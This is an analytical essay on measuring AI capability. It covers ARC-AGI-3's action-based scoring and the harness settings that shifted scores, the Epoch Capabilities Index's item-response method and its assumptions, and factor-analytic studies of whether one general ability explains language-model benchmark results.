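ARC-AGI-3 scores each level by comparing the system's number of actions with the median person's. A system that needs 20 actions where the median person needed 10 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Using fewer actions than the median person earns a small, capped bonus. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. A system that finishes only the first three levels, using twice the human number of actions on each, gets 25% of 6/15, or 10%, although it has completed 60% of the levels. An ARC-AGI-3 score is therefore not the share of games a system can solve, and it isn't comparable with a percentage on the older versions.

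ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

### The scores

The best AI system scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025. The winner of that year's competition, which limited computing costs, reached 24%. In July 2026, ARC Prize verified a score of 92.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

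ARC-AGI-3 scores began even lower. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that at launch the baseline was the second-best of ten players, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37%. By April ARC Prize had switched the baseline to the more lenient median, and its revised table put Anthropic's Opus 4.6 first with 0.50%. A lead of a tenth of a point isn't meaningful when scores are this low. A model that completed only the first of five levels in every game, as efficiently as the median person, would have scored 6.7%.

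The table uses figures from ARC Prize's *Results*, as they stood on 22 November 2026.

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September | 89.2% | 35.00% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | October | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 94.2% | 99.09% |
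| GPT-6.2 | November | 95.8% | 100.00% |

A high score on ARC-AGI-2 did not guarantee a high score on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.6 beat Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-2's puzzles but scored only a quarter as much as Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3's games. Some of that difference was due to the harness, though, and the results list doesn't include the harness used for each score.

ARC Prize's annual competition also continued, with $2 million in prizes. Submissions closed on 2 November, and ARC Prize scheduled the results for 4 December 2026.

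### What the harness lets a model remember

GPT-5.6's score of 7.8% puzzled OpenAI, since the model had beaten much longer video games. Its researchers found two causes in ARC Prize's harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from its past moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI changed both settings so that the harness kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

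OpenAI's critics and supporters could easily misread GPT-5.6 Sol's new score of 38.3% on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares it with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5 earned its score on the harder private games. In the same article, Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use and that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3, provided that testers report them along with the cost, but he rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark.

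Experiments with such harnesses show why. Researchers at Duke University built one while working with three public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but the score stayed at 0% on a different game. The model could evidently read the screen and operate the controls, but it needed a strategy supplied by people, and that strategy did not work on every game. Agno, which makes software for AI agents, reported a similar effect when a weaker Gemini model read notes written by GPT-5.6: its score on the public games rose from 37% to 96%. In Chollet's terms, these gains come from extra priors.

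When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. The *Standard harness* is the same for every company, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The *Provider Adapter* also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI built for its own models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for different amounts of reasoning, including these:

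| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 62.7% when it could rely only on its own notes, and 99.9% with OpenAI's system for managing its memory, which is closer to what a customer uses. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, but the Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because the human testers did not forget their reasoning after each move. Under the Standard harness, Astra oddly did better with no private reasoning than with a little, possibly because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in the notes, which the harness keeps.

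TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning in the adapter scored 34 points higher than Astra with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. TNW also corrects its own earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6's 7.8%, since the two scores came from different harnesses. But the headline goes too far, because the model matters a great deal as well as the memory settings. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 scored 7.8%. With much the same memory settings as the adapter, GPT-5.6 had reached only 38.3%, even though the games were easier.

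### Learning, searching or practising

Chollet intended a solved puzzle to show that the system had worked out a new rule from little experience. But the system could also have solved it by trying a huge number of possibilities or by practising on similar puzzles.

Early results relied heavily on search. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. Some later successes were expensive. A forum post, *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), reports that a preview of o3 needed about $200 per puzzle to score 75% on ARC-AGI-1. Less than a year later, Gemini 3 Pro matched that score for 49 cents per puzzle. A survey, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), finds that systems with similar accuracy can differ in efficiency by a factor of more than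 a thousand. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure of efficiency, which is central to the definition.

ARC-AGI-3's scoring penalises blind search within the game. The winner of a 2025 preview competition learned to predict which actions would change the screen, explored as widely as it could and scored 12.58%. Astra, running with the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, which is strong evidence that it wasn't relying on trial and error. The score ignores whatever the model does between actions, so a high score doesn't mean a run was cheap. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game before bonuses.

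Practice is harder to exclude because the public puzzles are similar enough to ARC Prize's private test puzzles to learn from. A developer can ask a model to invent thousands more, check the solutions automatically, train on the successful reasoning, and repeat. ARC Prize believes that AI companies have, deliberately or not, trained on enough such material to weaken both older versions as tests. Its evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained grids of numbers and never mentioned ARC or colours, yet the model referred in its reasoning to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers. This strongly suggests that the model was trained on ARC data, but it does not show how much the training raised its score.

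Small models provide better evidence of how much practice can achieve. Cognizant, an IT company, trained a model with 75 million parameters on ARC data alone, and reports that it solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles. The model can't hold a conversation or fix a bug, and it solved only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, by the researcher Mithil Vakde, describes a similar small model that got 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde notes that the training puzzles contain every concept the test puzzles need. Both results are self-reported, but they show that a system can do well on ARC-AGI-1 without being general in any ordinary sense.

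These models learn from about a thousand puzzles rather than most of the internet, which counts in their favor under Chollet's definition of intelligence. But the definition also includes scope, and these models solve only a single kind of puzzle. *PotARCin* (2026) examines a related question about ARC-AGI-1, whether a system that solves a puzzle has acquired the rule as a skill it can reuse in closely related applications. In the made-up puzzle above, a solver who has understood the rule should also be able to keep the largest of twelve shapes.

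ARC-AGI-3 makes practice less useful. Only 25 of its games are public, and the other 110 are harder and mostly work differently. ARC Prize reports that one competitor found that scores on the public games didn't reliably predict scores on the hidden ones. ARC Prize also found that Astra wrote down each game's mechanics in its own compact notation and used the notes to plan. This looks like learning during the game, but it would look much the same if Astra had practised on thousands of other invented games. OpenAI's training data is not public, so outsiders can't check whether it did. If it did, its score of 99.9% would be evidence that it can learn short puzzle games rather than that it can learn in general.

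### Moving the target

ARC Prize has replaced its test twice, each time starting on the new version before AI had solved the old one. Chollet and his colleagues started work on ARC-AGI-2 in late 2021, when the first version was far from solved. They held the preview competition for ARC-AGI-3 in the summer of 2025, when even the best competition entries still failed most of ARC-AGI-2. These dates count against the suspicion that the foundation refuses to admit defeat and simply replaces its test whenever AI beats the old one, though the *ARC-AGI-3* paper openly describes the gap between AI and human intelligence as "definitionally a moving target".

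The construct has also stayed mostly the same. In both 2019 and 2026, Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. Puzzles that supply the examples test only part of this, because people often have to decide for themselves what to try and what to aim for, so adding exploration and goals is a reasonable refinement. However, as with SPEC's suites, scores on successive versions do not form a single trend.

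The low starting scores deserve more suspicion than the replacements. ARC Prize looks for tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI", so every new version starts with a large gap by design. Someone who looked for the opposite could fill a benchmark with ten-digit multiplications, and people would score near zero. The 0.50% of March 2026 showed that current models had a particular weakness, but not how far they were from human intelligence overall. According to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, Chollet told Fast Company that any rapid improvement in the scores would represent real progress towards AGI, and scores were near 100% within six months.

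### Passing and failing

At Astra's launch, OpenAI quoted ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, as saying that the model was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further, saying that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about this time, perhaps to this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

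ARC Prize considers Astra a major advance but writes, "we are not claiming that it is AGI." When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life. *Live Science* also reports complaints that Astra's score relied on heavy prompt optimisation. That criticism seems weaker because, according to ARC Prize, the Provider Adapter manages the model's memory and contains no advice about the games.

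Others question the definition of intelligence behind ARC-AGI. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it is the only one. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that Chollet's approach may tie AGI so closely to one class of puzzle that the benchmark ends up measuring aptitude for those puzzles. Results since September support this worry. GPT-6.2 has a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, but its Astra version answered only 62.5% of questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly in all five attempts, according to OpenAI figures reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). That standard is strict, and people might not meet it either, but the puzzle score did not predict this result.

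A more modest claim is that passing ARC is necessary for general intelligence but not sufficient. A generally intelligent system should be able to solve simple unfamiliar puzzles, but a system that solves them may still lack many other abilities. Training on similar puzzles weakens the evidence from a pass much more than the evidence from a failure. Suppose that 95% of general systems and 5% of other systems would pass a puzzle test. A pass then multiplies the odds that a system is general by 19, and a failure divides them by 19. If developers train on similar puzzles until 60% of the other systems pass too, a pass multiplies the odds by only about 1.6, but a failure still divides them by 8.

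This argument justifies using ARC as a warning against inflated claims. In 2023 it was fair to say that a model with excellent exam marks and almost no success on ARC lacked an ability that most people have. But the argument assumes that a general system would pass, and ARC-AGI-3 shows that one could easily fail. GPT-5.6's score on the public games nearly tripled when it could remember its own reasoning, so the test conditions caused much of its failure. A system would score only 11% if it finished every level but used three times as many actions as humans. And if OpenAI's estimate is right, the average human tester would score below 50%, though nobody disputes that people have general intelligence.

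## The Epoch Capabilities Index: combining many benchmarks into one score

ARC-AGI uses one kind of task, so a single weakness, such as a harness that discards earlier context, can sharply lower a score. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) reduces that risk by combining scores from 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Overview* presents the result as a single "general capability" scale.

Epoch built the index to compare models over long periods. Individual benchmarks rarely allow this because they saturate, meaning top scores get so high that the test no longer separates good systems. In Epoch AI's data, the original GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of a maths contest. More than two years later, GPT-5 scored about 90% on OTIS Mock AIME. GSM8K is too easy to compare GPT-5 with its rivals, while OTIS Mock AIME was too hard to compare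 GPT-4 with other models of its time.

### Linking tests through the models that took them

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. Google DeepMind funded the paper and some of its researchers are co-authors, but Epoch alone owns the index. The method resembles item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. Each model gets one number for its capability, and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope:

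expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how fast the score changes with capability around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. A model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, and about 35 more on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08.

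The formula makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test. Suppose that model X took only an easy test and scored 80%, while model Y took only a hard test and scored 40%. Model Z took both, scoring 90% on the easy test and 20% on the hard one. Suppose also that other models' results have already shown that both tests have a slope of 0.1. Solving the formula for the gap gives

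capability − difficulty = ln(score / (1 − score)) / slope

Z is therefore 22.0 points above the easy test's difficulty and 13.9 points below the hard test's, so the hard test is 35.8 points more difficult. X is 13.9 points above the easy test. Y is 4.1 points below the hard test, so it is 31.8 points above the easy one. Y leads X by about 18 points, although Y's raw score was half of X's.

That lead depends on Z's scores being sound. If Z had seen some of the easy test's questions in training and would otherwise have scored 80% on it, the hard test would be only 27.7 points more difficult than the easy one, and Y's lead over X would shrink to about 10 points. The leak would have nearly doubled Y's lead even though it affected neither X's scores nor Y's.

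Nordhaus linked his computer speed tests in a similar way, using machines scored on both an old and a new test. ECI has many more links. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and looked for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced all the scores. Epoch now uses a Bayesian method, which also gives a range of plausible values for each model. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near either end are little help in estimating how capable the model is.

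### What has to be true for the links to hold

The formula allows for only one kind of ability. Ho and colleagues admit that this assumption is false, and made it because it was the simplest to try. In their results, several of Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while some of Google's Gemini models did the reverse. Epoch also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, so a model can score 160 in mathematics and 155 overall.

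The method also assumes that a benchmark is as difficult for a new model as for an old one. Contamination violates this assumption because a leaked test becomes easier for later models. A better harness also makes a test easier, and many scores come from outside sources that used different harnesses. Some scores come from developers, who may report only their best results. Epoch AI runs its own tests and collects independent ones to limit this problem. It also sees some evidence that developers of open models, which anyone can download, optimise more aggressively for benchmarks. If so, the index understates how far behind those models are.

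Finally, the benchmarks have to represent the abilities readers care about. Ho and colleagues say that their collection probably leans towards subjects such as mathematics and reasoning, and that benchmarks often lack realism. The weights are also partly arbitrary, because splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would roughly double its weight without changing the questions. As with SPEC's suites, the method does not weight tasks by their value to users.

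### What a 15-point gain means

Benchmark scores alone can't determine where the scale starts or how large a point is. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the gaps between them the same, so the expected scores don't change. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope doesn't change them either. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

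A gain of 15 points is therefore three quarters of the distance between those two models. It doesn't mean that a model can do 15% more work or replace a certain number of employees. How much the gain changes a model's benchmark score depends on the benchmark and the starting point. By Epoch's formula, a rise from 140 to 155 takes a model from about 39% to 68% on WeirdML and from about 25% to 88% on ARC-AGI. Another 15 points would add about 19 percentage points on WeirdML but only about 11 on ARC-AGI.

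The closest translation of index points into practical terms comes from Epoch, which observed when it launched the index that a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. A gain of 15 points would then mean tasks eight times as long. But this was only a correlation at the time, and it is hard to check whether the newest models still fit it because METR can no longer reliably measure horizons beyond 16 hours.

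Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, evaluates every model itself with one harness on a fixed set of benchmarks, as Zhu (2026) explains in *One Capability or Many?*. This makes its index cleaner than ECI for comparing current models. But the tasks change between numbered versions of the index, so scores from different versions are not comparable. Suppose a model scores 90, 60 and 30 on an index that averages three tests, giving it an overall score of 60. If a new version replaces the easiest test with one on which the model scores 15, its overall score drops to 35, though the model is the same.

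Adding a hard test to ECI does not by itself lower models' scores, because the method assigns the test a high difficulty. Published scores can still change, because Epoch AI recalculates all of them as new results come in. One Epoch table put OpenAI's o1 just under 141, and a later one put it at 142.7. That revision equals about seven weeks of progress at the recent pace of the leading models.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

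Epoch mainly uses the index to track the best models over time. Ho and colleagues also used their scale to estimate how quickly training methods improve. They found that the computation needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold a year, but the estimates ranged from no improvement to a fiftyfold fall. They also extended the trend to October 2028 and projected a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

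Their best-known finding is that the leading models' capabilities grew 1.95 times as fast after April 2024 as before, narrowly missing the twofold threshold they had used for an acceleration. They found this by fitting two straight lines to those capabilities and letting the data determine where the lines met. When they ran the same method on simulated data in which progress never sped up, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

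Later results make it less likely that the speed-up was due to chance. According to Epoch AI, the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering. The best score among models without such reasoning rose by 6 points a year. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, the best score rose from 126.2 to 130, or about 3 points a year. GPT-4's score has a 90% interval of 120.8 to 130.1, but even the lowest value implies a rise of only about 7 points a year.

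The choice of benchmarks could still explain part of the change. Reasoning models were especially good at contest mathematics. On OTIS Mock AIME, o1 scored 73%. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 two months later without this kind of reasoning, and it scored 38%. If difficult mathematics makes up a large share of the newer tests, the index will count progress in mathematics as general progress.

Recalculating the index without the mathematics and coding benchmarks would show whether the 2024 speed-up was limited to those subjects. A second check is to remove, one at a time, the benchmarks that link models from before and after the break. If the speed-up largely disappeared without one or two of them, it would depend on whether those benchmarks had stayed equally difficult. A third is to replace the logistic curve with other S-shaped curves, since a different curve can stretch one part of the scale and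 compress another. Ho and colleagues report that changing the minimum number of benchmarks per model made little difference to their results, but this doesn't test whether the speed-up was limited to certain subjects.

The period before the break is also short. A reader of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the launch post on LessWrong, objected that the index leaves out models from before 2023. The reader suggested extending the index back with older, saturated benchmarks, which would also test whether the method will still work when today's benchmarks saturate.

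Ho and colleagues note that growth in METR's time horizons appears to have sped up by a similar factor, about 1.75, in 2024. This provides some support, but METR's tasks also consist largely of software work that a program can grade, and METR's estimate of recent growth changed noticeably when it enlarged its suite. The acceleration on benchmarks of this kind is probably real, but the evidence that all abilities sped up together is much weaker.

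### Epoch's case for a broader ability

Epoch AI compares ECI to an IQ test because it is meant to capture an ability useful for many tasks rather than skill at particular ones. If such an ability exists, the index should predict results on tasks that were not used to calculate it.

Ho and colleagues tested this with METR's time horizons. They fitted a line relating capability to the logarithm of the horizon for about 60% of the models that METR had measured, then used it to predict the horizons of the rest. Capability explained 85% of the variation in the horizons. When they used single benchmarks instead, the median for the 18 with enough data was 62%. Predictions from SWE-bench Verified were worse than guessing the average horizon for every model, which is surprising for a test of programming. These results suggest that combining benchmarks removes some of the peculiarities of each.

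This is Epoch's best evidence, but it is weaker than it looks, because newer models tend to do better on nearly everything and two measures can agree closely just because both rise over time. A harder test would be to predict which of several models released in the same month has the longest horizon. Ho and colleagues also show that estimated capability predicts scores on individual benchmarks quite well, explaining 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But they estimated capability from those same scores, so a fairly close match was to be expected.

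### The same ranking with different distances

An index can rank models correctly but still get the distances between them wrong. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) shows how much this error can matter when someone uses the distances for another purpose.

To measure how fast AI services had become cheaper, Zhu estimated each model's capability from 4,605 benchmark scores, using a scale much like Epoch's, and worked out how the price of a given level of capability had changed. Tracking the prices of existing models would miss most of the change, because companies rarely cut those prices and instead release better models at similar prices. Existing models' prices fell by only about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026.

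Distances between scores matter here because the same ranking of models can imply different price declines. Suppose that in January a model with a capability of 1 costs $1, one with a capability of 2 costs $2, and each further unit doubles the price. In July a better model appears, also at $2. If its capability is 3, it would have cost $4 at January's rates, so the quality-adjusted price has halved. If its capability is 2.5, it would have cost $2.83, so the quality-adjusted price has fallen by only 29%.

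Zhu's scale relied on ten benchmarks to connect older and newer models. Of the nine that Zhu could test, six worked differently for models released in different years. Contamination could cause this, but so could other differences between older and newer models. Zhu then rebuilt the scale without those six. The original and rebuilt scales ranked 496 models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.998, but the estimated fall in prices was smaller on the rebuilt scale. The table gives yearly rates in natural logarithms, with the equivalent percentage fall in brackets. Each row uses a different method to handle the uncertainty in the capability estimates.

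| Treatment of uncertainty | All ten benchmarks | Without the six |
|---|---|---|
| Draw 20 plausible values for each model | 0.51 (40%) | 0.34 (29%) |
| Pull uncertain estimates towards the average | 0.75 (53%) | 0.35 (30%) |
| Ignore the uncertainty | 0.89 (59%) | 0.38 (32%) |

The models on sale improved by about the same amount on both scales. But without the six benchmarks, a given difference in capability corresponded to a much smaller difference in price, so the same improvement was worth less.

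The size of this effect is uncertain. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu puts it at 0.49 log points a year. The November 2026 revision of the price study gives 0.40 when uncertain estimates are pulled towards the average and 0.51 when the uncertainty is ignored. With the plausible values, which Zhu chose before the analysis, the effect is 0.17, with a 95% interval from −0.32 to 0.67. The revision covers a slightly shorter period than the first version, which may explain why its estimates differ from 0.49. Zhu also used a test from the same study to pick the six benchmarks, so the experiment can't confirm that they were contaminated.

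Zhu's scale and ECI rank 504 models similarly, with a correlation of 0.93. Both rely on shared benchmarks to place old and new models on one scale, so ECI may have the weakness found in Zhu's scale. Removing a few suspect benchmarks probably wouldn't change ECI's rankings, except among models that are nearly tied. Epoch's estimate that progress almost doubled in speed after April 2024 is less secure because it depends on the size of the gaps between models' scores.

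## Whether one general ability explains benchmark scores

The Epoch index summarizes each model in a single number, which works well only if scores on different benchmarks are correlated. If they are, even one narrow test could indicate how a model would score on the others. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about why people's scores on different tests are correlated, and researchers have recently applied the same statistical methods to language models.

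### Correlations and factors

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolchildren's results in classics, French, English, mathematics and music with their ability to tell musical notes apart. Every pair of results correlated positively, with coefficients from 0.40 to 0.83, where 0 means no relation and 1 is a perfect match. He attributed this to a single general ability, which psychologists came to call *g*.

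Language models' scores correlate in much the same way. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models from 2020 to early 2023 on 27 tasks from HELM, a large public suite of language tests. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. The table shows four of the tasks: MMLU (exam questions), GSM8K (school maths problems), MATH (harder maths problems) and NaturalQuestions (questions about Wikipedia passages).

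| | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH | NaturalQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| GSM8K | 0.85 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| MATH | 0.85 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.72 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 1 |

*Factor analysis* looks for a few unobserved quantities, or factors, that would produce such a table. With a single factor, and with everything in standard units, the model is

test score = loading × factor + a part specific to the test

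The specific parts don't correlate with one another, so the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.98 for both maths tests, 0.87 for MMLU and 0.71 for NaturalQuestions reproduce five of the six correlations to within 0.03. The square of a loading is the share of a test's variance that the factor accounts for, which is 96% for each maths test but only half for NaturalQuestions.

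The exception is the correlation between MMLU and NaturalQuestions. One factor predicts a correlation of 0.87 × 0.71, or 0.62, but the observed correlation is 0.81. These two tests apparently share something that the maths tests lack, such as a need to understand passages of text, and a second factor could represent it. With only 29 models, chance may also explain part of the gap.

### Thomson's alternative

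The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can appear even if nobody has a general ability. Suppose the mind contains 1,000 independent elements, each test draws on 600 of them at random, and a person's score is the sum of their strengths in those 600. Each element of one test has a 60% chance of being in another, so any two tests will share about 360 elements, and their scores will correlate at about 360 / 600, or 0.6.

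In general, if there are N elements of equal variance and each test draws on a fraction p of them, then

correlation = shared elements / elements per test = p²N / pN = p

If two tests draw on different fractions, p and q, their correlation is √p × √q, a product of one number per test, as in Spearman's model. Factor analysis of such scores will find one strong general factor, with a loading of √0.6, or 0.77, on every test in the example. A table of correlations therefore can't show which account is right.

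In Spearman's model, a rise in general ability raises every score, whereas in Thomson's, strengthening one element raises only the scores of tests that use it. The narrow mechanisms that researchers have found inside language models, such as one for addition, look more like Thomson's elements. They are weak evidence for his model, though, because narrow mechanisms are probably the easiest to find.

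### From one factor to eight

Burnell and colleagues found three factors, which they labelled comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). Together the factors accounted for 82% of the variance, and correlations between them ranged from 0.22 to 0.51. The model fitted poorly, scoring 0.70 on an index for which researchers usually want at least 0.90, but a second method better suited to small samples grouped the tasks in nearly the same way.

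David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) used a much larger collection of openly available models, according to Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). They tried to group the tests by the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which Freiesleben also recommends as a starting point. No version with those separate abilities fitted acceptably. The version that fitted had a general factor, which accounted for about 66% of the variance, and one narrower factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge.

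In the same year Yangjun Ruan and colleagues summarised 77 models' scores on seven benchmarks with a related method, principal component analysis. The first component accounted for about 80% of the variance and the first three for 96.7%. They used these three components and results from weaker models to predict how stronger models would do on complex tasks outside the seven benchmarks. Their predictions were more accurate than those based on model size or training computation. This is good evidence that a few numbers can predict performance on many tasks. It doesn't settle how many abilities there are, because principal components also include variation specific to individual tests, which factor analysis separates out.

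Newer studies disagree even more about the number of factors. Zhu cites a 2026 study by Maimon and colleagues that found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. Zhu's own analysis of leading models kept only one, and Kearns's analysis of thousands of open models kept five.

| Study | Models | Tests | Average correlation | Factors kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 0.56 | 3 |
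| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | 2 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 0.64 | 5 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 0.79 | 1 |

Kearns and Zhu used the same rule to decide how many factors to keep, and their answers differ less than they seem to. The rule, *parallel analysis*, compares the real scores with random numbers in a table of the same size and keeps a factor only if it accounts for more variance than chance would produce. In Zhu's data, the strongest factor accounted for as much variance as 9.53 of the 12 tests, far above the chance level of 1.79. The second accounted for 0.91, below the 1.57 it needed to be kept. Random numbers produce larger spurious factors in a table of 96 models than in a table of thousands, so a minor factor could easily pass in Kearns's sample and fail in Zhu's. Zhu's one-factor result therefore means that 96 models were not enough to establish a second factor.

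### Model size and release date

A general factor among language models could mostly reflect their size, because larger models tend to do better at almost everything. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and this number is published for many models.

Kearns tested whether one general ability explains scores on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of multiple-choice tasks such as detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. In a standard factor analysis, the largest factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. Model size explained 47% of the differences between models on that factor. Kearns concludes that the general factor is illusory and best explained as a stand-in for model size.

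Kearns's own results support a weaker conclusion. Adjusting every score for model size lowered the average correlation between tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48, so models of the same size that do well on one task still tend to do well on others. Kearns also predicted the best scores on each task from models' results on the other 18. The average squared error was two to three times as large when predicting from size alone as when predicting from the other scores, so those scores evidently contain much information that size does not.

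The main evidence for the illusion is that the 72% factor disappears in Kearns's preferred model, where the largest factors account for 41%, 36% and 14%. But that model both includes size and rescales the scores to allow for an S-shaped relation between ability and score. When Kearns rescaled the scores without including size, the split was almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The rescaling seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and the adjustment for size added little.

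Even a perfect correlation between model size and the general factor would not rule out a general ability, since larger models might have more of it. Kearns reports that size explained 25% of the variation in the general factor in Ilić and Gignac's study, while Zhu gives a correlation of about 0.6, which would correspond to 36%. By either account, size explained less than half of the variation.

Companies rarely publish the size of their leading models now, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. The scores came from Artificial Analysis's leaderboard in July 2026. The 96 rows are model configurations, and some models appear more than once with different reasoning settings. All twelve benchmarks correlated positively. Parallel analysis supported only one factor, but Zhu extracted three to measure how dominant the largest was. It accounted for 74.5% of the common variance. Release date explained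 about half of the differences between models on that factor.

Zhu then removed the part of each score that could be predicted from release date and repeated the analysis. The largest factor's share fell by 14.9 points, from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 32.7 points to a rise of 5.3, so the data are compatible with no change. With only one row per model, the share fell by 24.1 points from a higher starting value of 90.2%. Measuring agreement by rank instead of by score gave a share of 94.5% before any adjustment. The largest factor dominates in all these versions, but its share depends heavily on the method.

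Adjusting scores for release date also removes real progress. Models released in 2026 are better than those from 2025 partly because their developers found better training methods, and the adjustment removes this improvement along with any effects of fashion or practice. The adjusted scores show how a model compares with others of about the same age, which is also what a buyer choosing between current models wants to know.

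### Whether one index loses information

If one general ability explained everything that benchmarks have in common, several factors would predict a new score no better than a single index. Zhu tested this on the four benchmarks in the collection that imitate paid work, such as operating a computer through typed commands or following a bank's procedures. For each one, Zhu predicted models' scores from their results on the other eleven benchmarks. To keep the test fair, Zhu re-estimated the factors each time from one group of models and predicted the scores of another group.

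| Information used | Share of variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| Release date and model size | 0.459 |
| Largest factor alone | 0.110 |
| Average of the other eleven scores | 0.771 |
| Three factors | 0.808 |

A plain average of benchmark scores explained 77% of the variation on a benchmark left out of the average, which strongly supports using a general index in practice. Three factors explained another 3.7 percentage points (95% interval 1.9 to 5.5), or about a sixth of the variation the average had missed.

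The gain from using three factors instead of the average depends on the prediction method. It appeared with both of Zhu's linear methods, which add up weighted factors. With two methods based on decision trees, which split models into groups by thresholds, the three factors did worse than the average on all four targets. The tree methods were less accurate overall, so the linear result deserves more weight, but a gain that reverses with the method is weak evidence of distinct abilities.

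The 11% for the largest factor alone is strange, since this factor held three quarters of the common variance. Zhu notes that the data only weakly determine its direction, which may be why. A factor that looks dominant in the structural analysis can still summarize models' scores poorly, and the plain average was far more useful here.

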